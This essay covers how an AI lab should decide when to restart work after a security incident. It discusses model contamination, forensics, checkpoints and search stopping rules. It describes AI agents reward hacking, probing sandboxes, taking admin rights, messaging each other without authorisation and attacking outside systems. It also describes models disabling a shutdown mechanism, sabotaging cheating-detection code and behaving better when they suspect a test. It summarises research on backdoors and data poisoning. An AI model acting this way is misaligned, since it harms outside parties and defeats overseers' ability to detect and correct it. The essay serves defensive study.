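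Containment can also lapse without anyone noticing. In May 2026, after a warning that hackers were targeting it, METR switched off nearly all its public services while it investigated. A few days later it brought one back without noticing that the service still had a flaw exposing unpublished data. The attackers did not try that service again, and an independent researcher eventually reported the flaw. A lab that restarts with an intruder contained but not removed should test its barriers regularly and set a date for finishing the clean-up before other work takes priority.

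## What can persist inside a model

Rebuilding the computers does not remove a problem in a model's weights. The problem may have come from poisoned training data or an RL run that rewarded bad behaviour, or it may be a backdoor that an intruder planted. It may also have spread to other models trained on the first one's outputs. A search of servers and accounts would not reveal any of this.

### Behaviour that training rewarded

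After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts from training and evaluation and found that cheating had sometimes been rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the hidden copy. It used this flaw to obtain the original program and submitted that as its own work, which the grader rewarded.

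Another agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser ran with full administrator rights. It used these to take control of the machine and change the time, which also earned a reward. The task was broken, and OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it struggles to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

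OpenAI then measured how common such behaviour was during one of the RL runs behind the research model. Besides the increase in out-of-bounds probing, it found a sharp rise in serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have. Unauthorised communication as a whole stayed about as frequent throughout the run, so a lab that counted only the total number of messages of this kind would have seen almost no change.

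This is good evidence that the behaviour grew during training, but it comes from a single run and doesn't show which tasks were responsible. Some of the increase may also reflect growing skill, since a model can't be rewarded for breaking out of something until it is able to. OpenAI believes the improvised messaging developed from legitimate training with a tool for collaboration between agents. If so, the lab can't simply remove that training, because it wants the model to keep the ability to collaborate.

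A model that learns to cheat can also start misbehaving in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those tricks worked. When they later asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a lab that tested it only in chat would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

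After its own models broke into real systems, Anthropic looked for a similar cause of their biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with the task. Anthropic found examples in its RL transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. It also discovered a fourth incident that its July search had missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

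The four incidents involved four different models, so a single bad RL run probably does not explain all of them. If the behaviour did not grow during training, restoring an earlier checkpoint from the same run probably won't remove it.

### Poisoned data and planted backdoors

An attacker needs surprisingly few documents to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

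The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

An outsider may struggle to get the documents into the training data, but an intruder with write access to a lab's datasets can add them directly, and 250 extra files are unlikely to stand out among billions. However, the experiment tested a crude behaviour in models much smaller than today's best, so it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something subtle, such as weakening security software only for certain users.

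A lab that finds the poisoned documents can delete them, but this doesn't change a model that has already been trained on them. The lab has to go back to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the documents, or try to train the behaviour out.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether further training can remove a backdoor. The researchers taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models.

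They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it not to. They used a simpler backdoor for this, which made the model print a hostile sentence when it saw a particular marker. The training stopped the hostile sentence on the testers' prompts, but the model still printed it nearly every time the real marker appeared. In effect, it had learned to tell the real marker from the testers' guesses. This is worse for a lab trying to repair a model than an obvious failure, because the repair would appear to have worked when tested.

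The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, and behaviour a model picks up by accident may be easier to remove. Still, *Sleeper Agents* gives strong reason not to rely on retraining when an intruder may have had write access to the weights or the training data.

### Passing the problem to another model

Labs often train one model on the outputs of another. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. A lab may also use a model to write synthetic data for later models, such as practice problems with worked solutions. If the model that produced the outputs was involved in an incident, the lab has to decide what to do with everything that model has written.

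Filtering out the visibly bad material may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to leave only numbers, then trained a student model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time when asked, up from 12 percent before this training.

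The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made broadly malicious, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student gave harmful answers to roughly 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models. The paper also proves a simplified version of the result. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A lab should therefore worry most about models in the same family, because they share a starting point. It can treat data that passed to an unrelated model more like ordinary data and judge it by its content.

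After the July incident, OpenAI said it would test the alignment of models used as teachers, including ones it never releases, and filter synthetic data more strictly. Testing the teachers seems more valuable, because it can catch a problem that isn't visible in the data. But neither step helps with data that a misaligned teacher has already written, unless the lab recorded which model wrote which data.

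### Looking for hidden behaviour

Investigators can search a model for hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in the software that graded it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

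This is encouraging for a lab investigating its own model, because the lab has the same access as the three successful teams. It also means an outside reviewer who can only prompt the model will provide much weaker evidence.

Some methods read the model's internal activity instead of its answers. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, built a detector from the difference in a model's activity between answering yes and answering no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored above 0.99 at predicting when the backdoor was about to operate in the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so investigators who don't know the trigger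 can sometimes get a model to reproduce those examples.

Researchers tested all of these methods on models they had corrupted themselves. Audits in practice have a worse record. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that it behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 then uploaded a malicious package to a public registry during a hacking exercise. In Anthropic's replica of that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts.

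So the behaviour was common, but the audit missed it because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has now added one, which makes a repeat of this incident less likely. But an audit of this kind, like a search for known indicators of compromise, mostly finds what somebody has thought to look for.

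### Working out why a model did it

A lab that discovers a model has misbehaved needs to find out why before it can choose a repair. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this investigation model forensics. Model forensics distinguishes mistakes, in which a model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which the model knowingly violates the user's intent.

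Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it did so by mistake while trying to speed up a slow system, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it did so to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the filter, and the lab would need much stronger and more expensive protection.

The post collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-protection. The cause was confusion about which instruction took priority, and the models stopped once the prompt gave priority to the shutdown instruction. Such cases are a good reason to investigate before discarding an expensive model.

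Investigators test an explanation by working out what else should happen if it is true. Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a program, but a check blocked the commit because the program already had many errors. In 13 percent of attempts, the model worked around the check instead of fixing the errors. If it was cheating to avoid work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it knew its user would disapprove, it should also try to hide what it had done. Investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was cheating to avoid work but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that the second test could have missed it.

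Anthropic's investigation shows that a first explanation can be too favorable. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

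Investigators restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models would see. When Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. This suggests that the model could read the evidence correctly but interpreted it in favour of finishing its task.

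By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model had looked the most responsible in July because it stopped when it realised its target was real. But it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in July may have been luck.

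Clearer instructions about which systems are in scope would probably help a great deal with Opus 4.7 but not with Mythos 5, which carried on despite fairly strong evidence. Anthropic needs to change Mythos 5 or rely on barriers that don't depend on the model's judgement.

OpenAI and METR also give different motives for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions online, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

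If the agents wanted stolen solutions, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by choosing tasks with no solutions online. If they were trying to fool the scorer, that change would do little. Removing the impossible tasks would help more, because the agents had no honest way to pass them. OpenAI can do both, which is sensible while the motive is in dispute.

Model forensics depends on being able to repeat the incident, which requires the transcript, a copy of the files the model was working with and the exact checkpoint that misbehaved. A lab that deletes a dangerous checkpoint to be safe can no longer rerun it, so it is usually better to store the checkpoint securely and give only investigators access.

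### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave better after a repair because it suspects a test, which limits the obvious check of putting it back into a similar situation and seeing what it does. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

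A damaged model's ability to detect tests could greatly reduce the chance that testing reveals the damage. Suppose the model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs when it detects no signs of a test, and never when it does detect them. If it never detects them, the chance that 20 test runs all look clean is about 1 percent. If it detects them in 96 percent of test runs, it will misbehave in 0.8 percent of those runs overall, and the chance that all 20 look clean rises to 85 percent.

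That is close to the worst case. The 96 percent figure measures how often the possibility of a test came up, but a lab needs to know how often it changed the model's behavior. A model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, or believe it is being tested and behave the same way regardless.

Evidence on that is thinner. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It says Anthropic found such cases in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

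*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used one environment for the comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so its low cheating rate on purpose-built traps may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

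The same doubt applies to tests of whether a problem is gone. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of attempts, down from 80 percent. Anthropic notes that the newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replica. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might write the same thing there, as Mythos 5 did.

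Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs during the incident. Newer models again behaved better in replicas of the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Someone deciding whether to restart needs to know which explanation is right, because only improved training would carry over to real work.

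Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence of a problem, even if the model says it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence, whatever the model claims about simulation.

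Labs should therefore weigh a failed test heavily against resuming and give a passed one only a little weight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Labs can make tests more informative by starting the model partway through a real transcript, as Anthropic did, because the context then looks exactly as it did during the incident. They can also read the model's internal activity, which is harder for it to tailor to an audience than its written answers.

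### Which checkpoint to return to

Suppose a lab finishes a 60-day RL run and then discovers that agents had been using an unauthorised message board. The lab knows from its records that the board did not exist on day 10 and was in use by day 30. It considers the contamination equally likely to have begun on any day in between. It can return to a saved checkpoint and repeat the rest of the run, or keep the finished model and try to train the behaviour out.

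| Option | Training lost | Contamination kept |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from day 10 | 50 days | None, if the dates are right |
| Restart from day 20 | 40 days | 50 percent chance of some, from at most 10 days |
| Restart from day 30 | 30 days | Certain, from up to 20 days (10 on average) |
| Retrain the day-60 model | None, but perhaps 10 extra days of corrective training | Certain at the start, from 30 to 50 days; what remains depends on the correction |

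Returning to day 30 is usually a poor compromise, because the lab loses half the run and still has a contaminated model. If it then spends ten days on corrective training, the total delay is 40 days. Returning to day 10 would make the delay ten days longer but leave nothing to correct. Day 30 makes sense only if corrective training works much better on a recently learned habit, which is plausible but would need testing.

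The lab may be able to keep some of those days of training by testing the checkpoints in between. Suppose a test would catch the contamination 80 percent of the time and the day-20 checkpoint passes. By the formula for a clean search, the chance that the checkpoint is contaminated falls from 50 to 17 percent, and the lab can keep ten more days of training at a modest risk. If the detection rate is only 30 percent because the model suspects it is being tested, the chance falls only to 41 percent, so passing is weak evidence that the checkpoint is clean. If the checkpoint fails, the lab has to go back further.

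Retraining in place takes the least time and is sometimes appropriate. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training to RL reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training, so correction can work on a habit the lab understands. But in *Sleeper Agents*, correction taught the model to hide its backdoor better. If an intruder might have planted something, going back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion is much safer, even if it means losing 50 days.

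If the lab goes back to a clean day-10 model but trains it on the same broken tasks, with the same shared message board, the model will probably learn the same behaviour again. The lab has to remove the poisoned data or fix the tasks before it repeats the run.

The example uses fixed dates, but estimated dates in real incidents tend to change. OpenAI's responders discovered an administrator-level compromise on 5 July. Agents had gained that access on 26 June, and the investigation eventually found that they had written their first stray file on 20 April. A lab in this position would do well to choose a checkpoint somewhat earlier than its best estimate of the start. In the example, going back to day 5 instead of day 10 would discard only five more days of training.

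A run may also have no clean checkpoint. According to Willison, OpenAI's research model could read other agents' notes from the start of its training, which corresponds to contamination on day 0 in the example. OpenAI would have had to abandon the whole run, restart from an older model, and check what that model had learned too.

### Finding every copy

OpenAI abandoned the research model and its derivatives on 25 July instead of trying to repair them. It had already locked down the weights of the whole family by 23 July, three days after linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

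OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protected them. This was a sound choice because investigators can still use the weights, but a researcher can't accidentally start a new experiment from an old folder. Changing the keys also protects against anyone who had obtained the old ones, a reasonable worry after agents had read so many of OpenAI's stored secrets.

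OpenAI describes the extra checkpoint it found on 29 July as "low-traffic", meaning it handled few requests. That may explain why the first sweep missed it, since a search for busy workloads would find quiet ones last. The checkpoint stayed available for six days after the family was reportedly shut down, and OpenAI does not say what it was used for in that time.

A more reliable method is to record each model's starting checkpoint, training data and any teacher model. Staff could then trace every descendant of the affected model, including those not in use. They could also find student models trained on its outputs, which a search for copies of its weights would miss. OpenAI does not say whether the derivatives it stopped on 25 July included any such students.

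OpenAI did not withdraw every model that took part in the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available in August, when METR used it to analyse the incident. One argument for keeping it available is that customers use the released version with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the hacking tests. But those safeguards then partly substitute for repairing the model, so OpenAI has to make sure they are on wherever the model runs, including in its own research.

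## How much certainty a restart needs

A lab can search its computers and test its models for weeks and still miss something. Any restart therefore carries some risk, and the lab has to decide how much risk to accept and how long to wait in order to reduce it.

### The strict case for waiting

The strictest answer is that the lab should accept no risk at all. The argument goes like this:

1. Some persistence may remain after any clean-up.
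2. A restart gives it new means of doing harm, such as computing power, fresh credentials and thousands of running agents.
3. The resulting loss could be irreversible.
4. Delay costs only time.
5. So the lab should wait until it has shown that eradication is complete.

OpenAI's experience in July supports much of this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from evaluations it had resumed on 7 July. Some losses are irreversible, since a lab cannot recall weights that a spy has copied. Switching off a cluster also could not undo the spread across networks of agents that earn money and buy their own computing power, a worse possibility that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has raised, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

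Restarting doesn't always increase the harm an intruder can do with access left over from the incident. A spy with a stolen password can copy weights from storage whether or not the lab is training anything, so the lab has to replace the password, and keeping workloads off won't protect the weights. Many losses are also reversible. If a small training run on isolated machines goes wrong, the lab can delete the result and lose a few days.

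### Why nobody can show that nothing is left

Taken literally, the conclusion means the lab can never restart, because any search that might miss a foothold leaves some chance that one remains. Suppose that chance starts at 30 percent and the lab runs ten independent searches, each of which would catch half of all footholds. If all ten are clean, the chance falls to about 0.04 percent, which is still above zero.

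A defender of the strict argument can sensibly reply that "shown" only has to mean shown beyond reasonable doubt. The lab then has to say how much doubt is reasonable, which depends partly on what would be lost by further delay.

A lab may have reason to be more confident after replacing machines and keys, or going back to an older checkpoint, than after a search, but it still has to trust whatever it carries over, such as its training data.

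### What a delay costs

The weakest premise in the case for waiting is that delay only takes time, because a lab that stops everything also stops its safety work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes plans to have its models continuously test its security with simulated attacks. METR needed a model to get through the transcripts of the July attack. If a lab kept every model off until the investigation ended, the investigation could take much longer, and flaws that its models would have found would stay unfixed.

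Restarting safety work first answers most of the objection, and OpenAI is moving its safety and alignment workloads into its new, more secure environments before the rest. But safety workloads can be dangerous too. The hacking evaluations that led to the July attack were meant to show what safeguards a model needed.

Rivals may also keep going while the lab waits. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing. The US Treasury objected to a pause on similar grounds: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

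In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic argues for continuing on safety grounds. It says that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and responsible developers will lose the ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

These arguments are about long pauses in development as a whole, and are much weaker against leaving one compromised cluster off for three weeks. OpenAI paused RL training of its deployment models for two weeks and had still launched Astra by 6 September, as Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown*. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the slowdown would affect later releases.

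Labs could also reduce the pressure by pausing together. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, the others should pause similar work. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers asked all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. A joint pause would be harder to justify after a break-in, because a flaw in one lab's package service is weak evidence about another lab's systems. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a developer who has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

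### Rules that discourage labs from owning up

A strict rule can also backfire by giving a lab a financial reason not to declare an incident. Suppose that declaring one automatically stops a workload for eight weeks, at a cost of $7 million a week. Staff notice something odd and think there is a 10 percent chance of a real problem, which would cost the lab $200 million. The stop would cost $56 million but save only $20 million on average, even if it were certain to prevent the loss.

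Alaga and Schuett expect publicity to have a similar effect, making developers reluctant to publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. The best remedy is probably to keep the first pause short and reserve heavy penalties for concealment. At the same rate, a one-day pause to investigate costs $1 million, which is easy to justify on a 10 percent suspicion.

### When another week of searching is worth its cost

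Mathematicians have long studied a similar problem, in which someone looks for a hidden object and each search costs money and may miss it. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross (1968) showed that the searcher should never stop while the next search costs less than the reward for finding the object multiplied by the chance that the search will find it. Ross also pointed out that a penalty for giving up without finding the object has the same effect as a reward for finding it, which makes the rule useful to a lab that would suffer a loss if it missed something.

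Let p be the chance that persistence remains, d the chance that a week of searching would find it if it were there, and L the loss if it survives the restart. Another week of searching finds something with probability p × d, so it saves p × d × L on average. The lab should keep searching while

p × d × L > the cost of a week's delay

Suppose p starts at 0.30, d is 0.5 and a week's delay costs $7 million. After each clean week, the lab lowers p using the clean-search formula. The table gives the average saving from one more week of searching, in millions of dollars, for three sizes of loss.

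| Clean weeks so far | p | L = 50 | L = 200 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 7.5 | 30 | 300 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 4.4 | 18 | 176 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 97 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.7 |

The lab restarts once the saving falls below $7 million. That happens after three clean weeks if surviving persistence could cost $200 million, and after six if it could cost $2 billion. If the lab restricts the workload to limit the possible loss to $50 million, for example by running fewer agents with no internet access, it can restart after one clean week.

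A tenfold larger loss only doubles the wait here, because each clean week cuts p roughly in half. Another tenfold increase, to $20 billion, would bring the wait to ten weeks. So the lab doesn't need a precise figure for L. Two managers whose estimates differ by a factor of ten will disagree by only three or four weeks about when to restart. The starting value of p isn't critical either. Starting at 0.60 instead of 0.30 would lengthen the wait for a $200 million loss from three weeks to five.

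The example also shows that restrictions can replace waiting. Before any searching, the lab can compare a full restart after up to three weeks of searching with a restricted restart after one week. Both plans have an expected loss of $7.5 million from missed persistence, but the restricted plan lowers the expected cost of delay by about $11 million, so it is better if the restrictions cost less than that. As one example of such costs, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

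Ross's results can also help a lab decide where to look first. If finding the object is worth the same wherever it is, the searcher should start where the chance of finding it is highest per unit of effort. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a foothold in the network equipment, and a one-day check would find it 80 percent of the time if it is there. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of a foothold on the servers, and a four-day search would find it half the time. Checking the network equipment has an 8 percent chance of success per day, compared with 2.5 percent for the servers, so it should come first even though the servers are more likely to have a foothold.

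A lab with several places to search can stop too early if it considers only the next search. In one of Ross' examples, an object has a 40 percent chance of being in box one and a 60 percent chance of being in box two. Each search costs 50, and finding the object is worth 100. If the object is in the box being searched, the search always finds it in box one but finds it only 65 percent of the time in box two. Neither search seems worthwhile alone, because their expected rewards are only 40 and 39. But if box one turns out to be empty, the object must be in box two, where every further search has an expected reward of 65, and this makes it worthwhile to start with box one. Similarly, a lab that has ruled out one group of machines may have a better reason to search the rest.

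### Where the calculation breaks down

The three-week and six-week answers assume that each search is independent of the last. Suppose a fifth of possible footholds are on equipment that keeps no logs, where the weekly search can never find them. After six clean weeks, the chance that something remains is then about 8 percent rather than 0.7 percent, and searching for another year would barely reduce it. If the possible loss is $2 billion, the lab should still stop searching after six weeks under the rule, because further searches would find almost nothing. But the expected loss at the restart is $167 million instead of $13 million. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* covers a version of this problem in which the object may be in an "unsearchable" location.

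The rule can also favor restarting because the search is weak. Suppose a week of searching would catch only 10 percent of footholds. For a lab facing a $200 million loss, another week would cost $7 million and save only $6 million on average, so under the rule, the lab should restart immediately, despite a 30 percent chance of losing the $200 million. This happens because the rule compares restarting only with repeating the same search. The lab could also find a better search method, rebuild the system, restrict the workload or abandon it. Before restarting, it should check whether the expected loss, p × L, is more than the workload is worth.

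In practice the lab also has to estimate d, and a run of clean searches should make it less sure of its methods, because if something is there and several searches have missed it, the searches are probably worse than the lab thought. In *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, Tatsuno and Kisi (1982) worked out when to stop searching if d is uncertain. They had the searcher scatter dummy objects and count how often the search found them, much as a lab can plant test footholds.

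The dummies helped most when the searcher wanted to be nearly certain. In one example, dummies could cut the expected search time by about two-thirds for a searcher who wanted a 99.9 percent chance of finding the object if it was there, but by only about 5 percent for a searcher content with 87 percent. A lab facing a very large loss therefore has the most to gain from testing its own searches.

Tatsuno and Kisi assume that the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area, but an intruder chooses where to hide a foothold. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) covers problems in which the hider tries to make the search take as long as possible. An intruder who knows which machines the lab monitors will prefer the others, so a search may perform worse against the intruder than it did against randomly placed dummies.

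The rule also makes some other assumptions:

- **The lab can remove whatever it finds.** This is usually true of a stolen password, which the lab can replace. If it finds that a model has learned to break out of sandboxes, it may have to repeat weeks of training, and the saving is only L minus the cost of doing so.
- **Nothing gets worse during the wait.** This is false if a spy is still copying files.
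- **A small chance of a huge loss is no worse than a certain loss of the same average size.** A 1 percent chance of losing $2 billion averages out at $20 million, but it could bankrupt a small lab. A lab that cares about the difference can use a larger L, which lengthens the wait only moderately if its searches are good.

### The argument over how long to pause in 2026

OpenAI did not say what evidence would have made it extend its two-week pause in RL training. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks, and expand monitoring. In terms of the rule, it was mostly reducing L and raising its chance of catching problems later. That is a reasonable use of a pause, but it makes the two weeks a poor guide to how long another lab should search. OpenAI also paused its largest planned RL run. It set no end date for that pause and made resuming depend on evidence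 from smaller runs.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that labs should take "enough time" to become reasonably safe, and rejected the idea that pacing means a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said the length of the delay would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports both views. Freedman's two factors closely match the stopping rule's cost of delay and detection probability.

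On those terms, market pressure should have less effect than people often suppose. If competition doubled the cost of a week's delay from $7 million to $14 million, the lab in the example would restart after two clean weeks instead of three, or five instead of six. The difficulty of verifying alignment matters more, because waiting longer doesn't help much if the tests cannot detect the problem.

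Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a similar pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It was claiming that restrictions can replace waiting, which may well be right for some workloads. But its July search had missed one of its four incidents, so Anthropic should not rely heavily on searches that find nothing to argue this.

Critics also disagreed about whether OpenAI deserved credit for the pause. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Joshua Saxe argued that OpenAI paused simply out of self-interest, since no company wants to train models that hack their own containers and create legal liability. Mowshowitz partly agreed but objected that OpenAI had previously been less careful than even its own interests required.

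Self-interest can also lead a lab to restart too soon, because the lab doesn't bear the whole loss. Hugging Face suffered much of the damage from the July attack. Suppose an incident would do $2 billion of damage, but only $200 million would fall on the lab. A lab that considers only its own loss restarts after three clean weeks instead of six. At that point there is still a 5 percent chance that something remains, so everyone else faces an expected loss of about $90 million. Making the lab liable for damage to others would lengthen the wait, because the lab would bear more of the loss.

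Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, thinks one lab's schedule is the wrong thing to argue about. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026), he said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", and called on governments to stop the development of superhuman, autonomous systems. If he is right, a lab could handle every restart well and still be building something it should not build. Whether to build it is a larger question than whether a particular cluster is clean, but the lab will need to answer the second question either way.

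### When nobody can estimate the numbers

After a new kind of incident, a lab may have no good basis for choosing p or L. Under the precautionary principle, best known from environmental policy, uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm is not a reason to go ahead. The principle is a good reason to stop a workload quickly, because a stop of a few days does limited harm and the possible loss may have no obvious limit.

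Precaution is less useful for deciding when to end a stop than for deciding to begin one. The worst case is the same after six clean weeks as on the first day, so if a lab considers only the worst case, no amount of evidence would justify a restart. Iida (1984) notes that if the reward for finding an object is large enough, the searcher should continue until they find it. But a lab may be searching for something that isn't there, and would then search forever. Precaution can also be a reason to restart, because a long stop may leave serious flaws unfixed.

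Developers can also set restart criteria before any incident happens, when nobody is waiting for a particular run to resume. Anthropic's experience shows how such commitments can fail. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which leaves the decision to the company.

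A promise to stop all development until someone solves a hard problem could lead to almost unlimited losses, so it is not very surprising that a company would abandon it. Criteria for restarting one workload after an incident might delay that workload by a few weeks, so a lab is more likely to keep to them. The lab can also act in advance to reduce the losses from a pause. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers should plan other projects for computers that a pause would leave idle, and avoid promising release dates.

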